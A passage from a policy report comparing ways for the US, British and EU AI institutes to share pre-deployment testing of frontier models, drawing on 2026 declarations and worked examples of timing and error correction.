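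The brief also suggests having the two bodies sometimes interpret the same results separately when the method is uncertain. This would cost much less than a second test. For example, AISI and the AI Office could both read the transcripts of a test for deception and compare their conclusions. They might find that one team had called an answer a lie and the other a mistake. But they wouldn't find a danger that the original test had failed to bring out.

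When Thurnherr and colleagues wrote the brief, AISI had evaluated 16 models and the AI Office hadn't carried out any technical evaluations. Recognition would therefore have meant the AI Office accepting British results, with none of its own to offer in return.

Trager and colleagues, in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), proposed certifying whole jurisdictions. A new international organisation would check whether each country's oversight of AI met agreed standards. Countries could ban imports of products that relied on AI from uncertified jurisdictions and stop exporting specialised chips to those jurisdictions. If the United States were certified, Britain would have some reason to trust American testing in general, much as peer evaluation gives a regulator reason to trust a laboratory. But the United States would have to let outsiders judge its regulators and risk trade restrictions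 if it failed.

### What have political leaders promised?

In September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission, called for "mandatory pre-deployment testing" of frontier models. Their statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), asks companies to include such testing in their safety protocols and to give qualified independent evaluators enough access. It doesn't specify whether governments would run any of the tests.

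The leaders also wanted governments to coordinate common standards and give countries in every region access to "trusted evaluation". They asked UN members to consider a new institution that could set standards and verify compliance. Their statement doesn't mention countries accepting one another's evaluation results. The United States, China, Britain, France and Japan hadn't signed it when Stanciuc (2026) reported on it in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*.

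Britain, France and Japan did sign the next statement, on 9 November, along with six other countries and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) commits the signatories to a common framework for evaluating frontier models. They also agreed to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format and create a shared public repository. They hope the International Network will help make results more comparable.

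A standard format would make foreign results easier to use, because officials could see which version of a model an institute had tested and how, but the Paris signatories didn't promise to rely on one another's results. The repository will be less useful for biological weapons and serious hacking, since many of those findings are sensitive. Developers promised to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves them room to refuse. The United States, home to most of the leading Western developers, didn't sign.

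That month, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation that would require outside testing and place evaluators inside AI companies. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. A foreign institute could use that time to check the first evaluator's work, if the American government allowed it.

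### Four arrangements for one model release

Suppose an American developer wants to release a model in the United States, Britain and the European Union. All three governments want to know how well the model can hack and whether users can get past its safeguards against biological misuse. The table shows four ways the governments could share the testing.

| Arrangement | Who tests | What the other governments receive | What they may repeat |
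|---|---|---|---|
| Shared data | CAISI | The full test file, including transcripts | Any test whose data they have reason to doubt |
| Lead evaluator | CAISI, with narrower checks by AISI and the AI Office | CAISI's findings and a description of what is new in the model | Subjects on lists they have published in advance |
| Joint test | One team from all three bodies | All the data, as the team produces it | Any part on which they disagree afterwards |
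| Accredited private evaluator | A company whose accreditation all three governments accept | The company's report, and its test file on request | A random sample of its tests |

Suppose also that the official test finds the model can't break into well-protected networks. A month after release, a university researcher connects it to better software tools, and it breaks into several. The model already had this ability when it was tested, but the testers hadn't found out how to bring it out.

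With shared data, as in chemicals regulation, Britain and the EU would have read CAISI's file and made their own decisions. All three decisions would now rest on the same weak test, so CAISI would have to send a correction and each government would reconsider. A cautious government might already have required extra safeguards because the score was close to its threshold. If the transcripts showed the model repeatedly failing because of clumsy tools, a careful reader in London could also have raised doubts before the release. This arrangement depends on CAISI being willing to share transcripts that might help an attacker.

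Under a lead evaluator, as in aviation, AISI might have chosen to check the biological safeguards and the AI Office to test the model in several European languages. Neither would have repeated the hacking test, so both would have missed the problem. They would probably then add hacking to their lists of subjects to test themselves until CAISI had improved its methods. Britain and the EU would also have to explain to their citizens why they had left hacking to the Americans.

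A joint test might have avoided the mistake, because one of the three institutes might have brought better tools. But the team would produce only one result, so if its members had settled on the weaker tools, they would have had no separate score to compare it with. They might also be slow to doubt a conclusion they had all signed. Once they accepted the researcher's finding, they could probably correct the result faster than under the other arrangements, because all three institutes would have the software and the records, and any could rerun the test with the new tools.

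If the evaluator were an accredited private company, the governments would first have to find out why it missed the danger. If it had been careless, they could suspend its accreditation, which would also cast doubt on its reports about other developers' models. If it had correctly followed an agreed method, suspending it would achieve little, because another accredited company would probably have got the same result. The governments would have to change the method, which might be difficult if they had left most of the testing to companies and employed few people who knew how to do it.

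Under any of these arrangements, the governments that relied on the test need to hear about the mistake quickly. An agreement could require the evaluator to notify all of them within five days, the European code's deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach.

They may not all be able to act on the warning. The European Commission can order urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, but only if the developer appears to have broken the AI Act. A developer that had followed the rules and relied in good faith on a faulty test might not appear to have broken it. AISI can't require a developer to give it access, so it could do little more than warn the public and ask the developer to fix the problem.

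### How much time would each arrangement save?

The European code suggests allowing at least 20 working days for most evaluations. Suppose each full test takes 20 days, a government needs five days to review a file or report, and a narrower check takes ten days and can run alongside the main test. Suppose also that three institutes need five days to plan a joint test and then share the work one team would have done. A team-day is one team working for one day.

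| Arrangement | Working days before release | Team-days of work |
|---|---|---|
| Three separate tests, one after another | 60 | 60 |
| Three separate tests at the same time | 20 | 60 |
| Shared data | 25 | 30 |
| Lead evaluator | 20 | 40 |
| Joint test | 25 | 35 |
| Accredited private evaluator | 25 | 35 |

All four arrangements would take much less work than three separate tests, but they would get the model released sooner only if the governments would otherwise have tested one after another. If the three institutes tested at the same time, the developer would wait 20 days, no longer than under any of the shared arrangements, but it would have to support three full tests at once.

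The differences between the four arrangements are small and depend on invented figures, so governments would do better to choose by which mistakes they most want to catch and which arrangement they can put into practice. Private evaluation could start soonest, because the European code already allows it, although governments would first have to agree on how to accredit the evaluators. Shared data would need an agreement on secrecy but no change to European law, since the AI Office can already consider a foreign report. A joint test has a precedent in the British and American work of 2024, but it would need the American government's consent each time. The lead-evaluator arrangement would take the most preparation. Britain and the EU would have to write down what they wanted CAISI to test, and the United States would have to promise them access to the model for their own checks.
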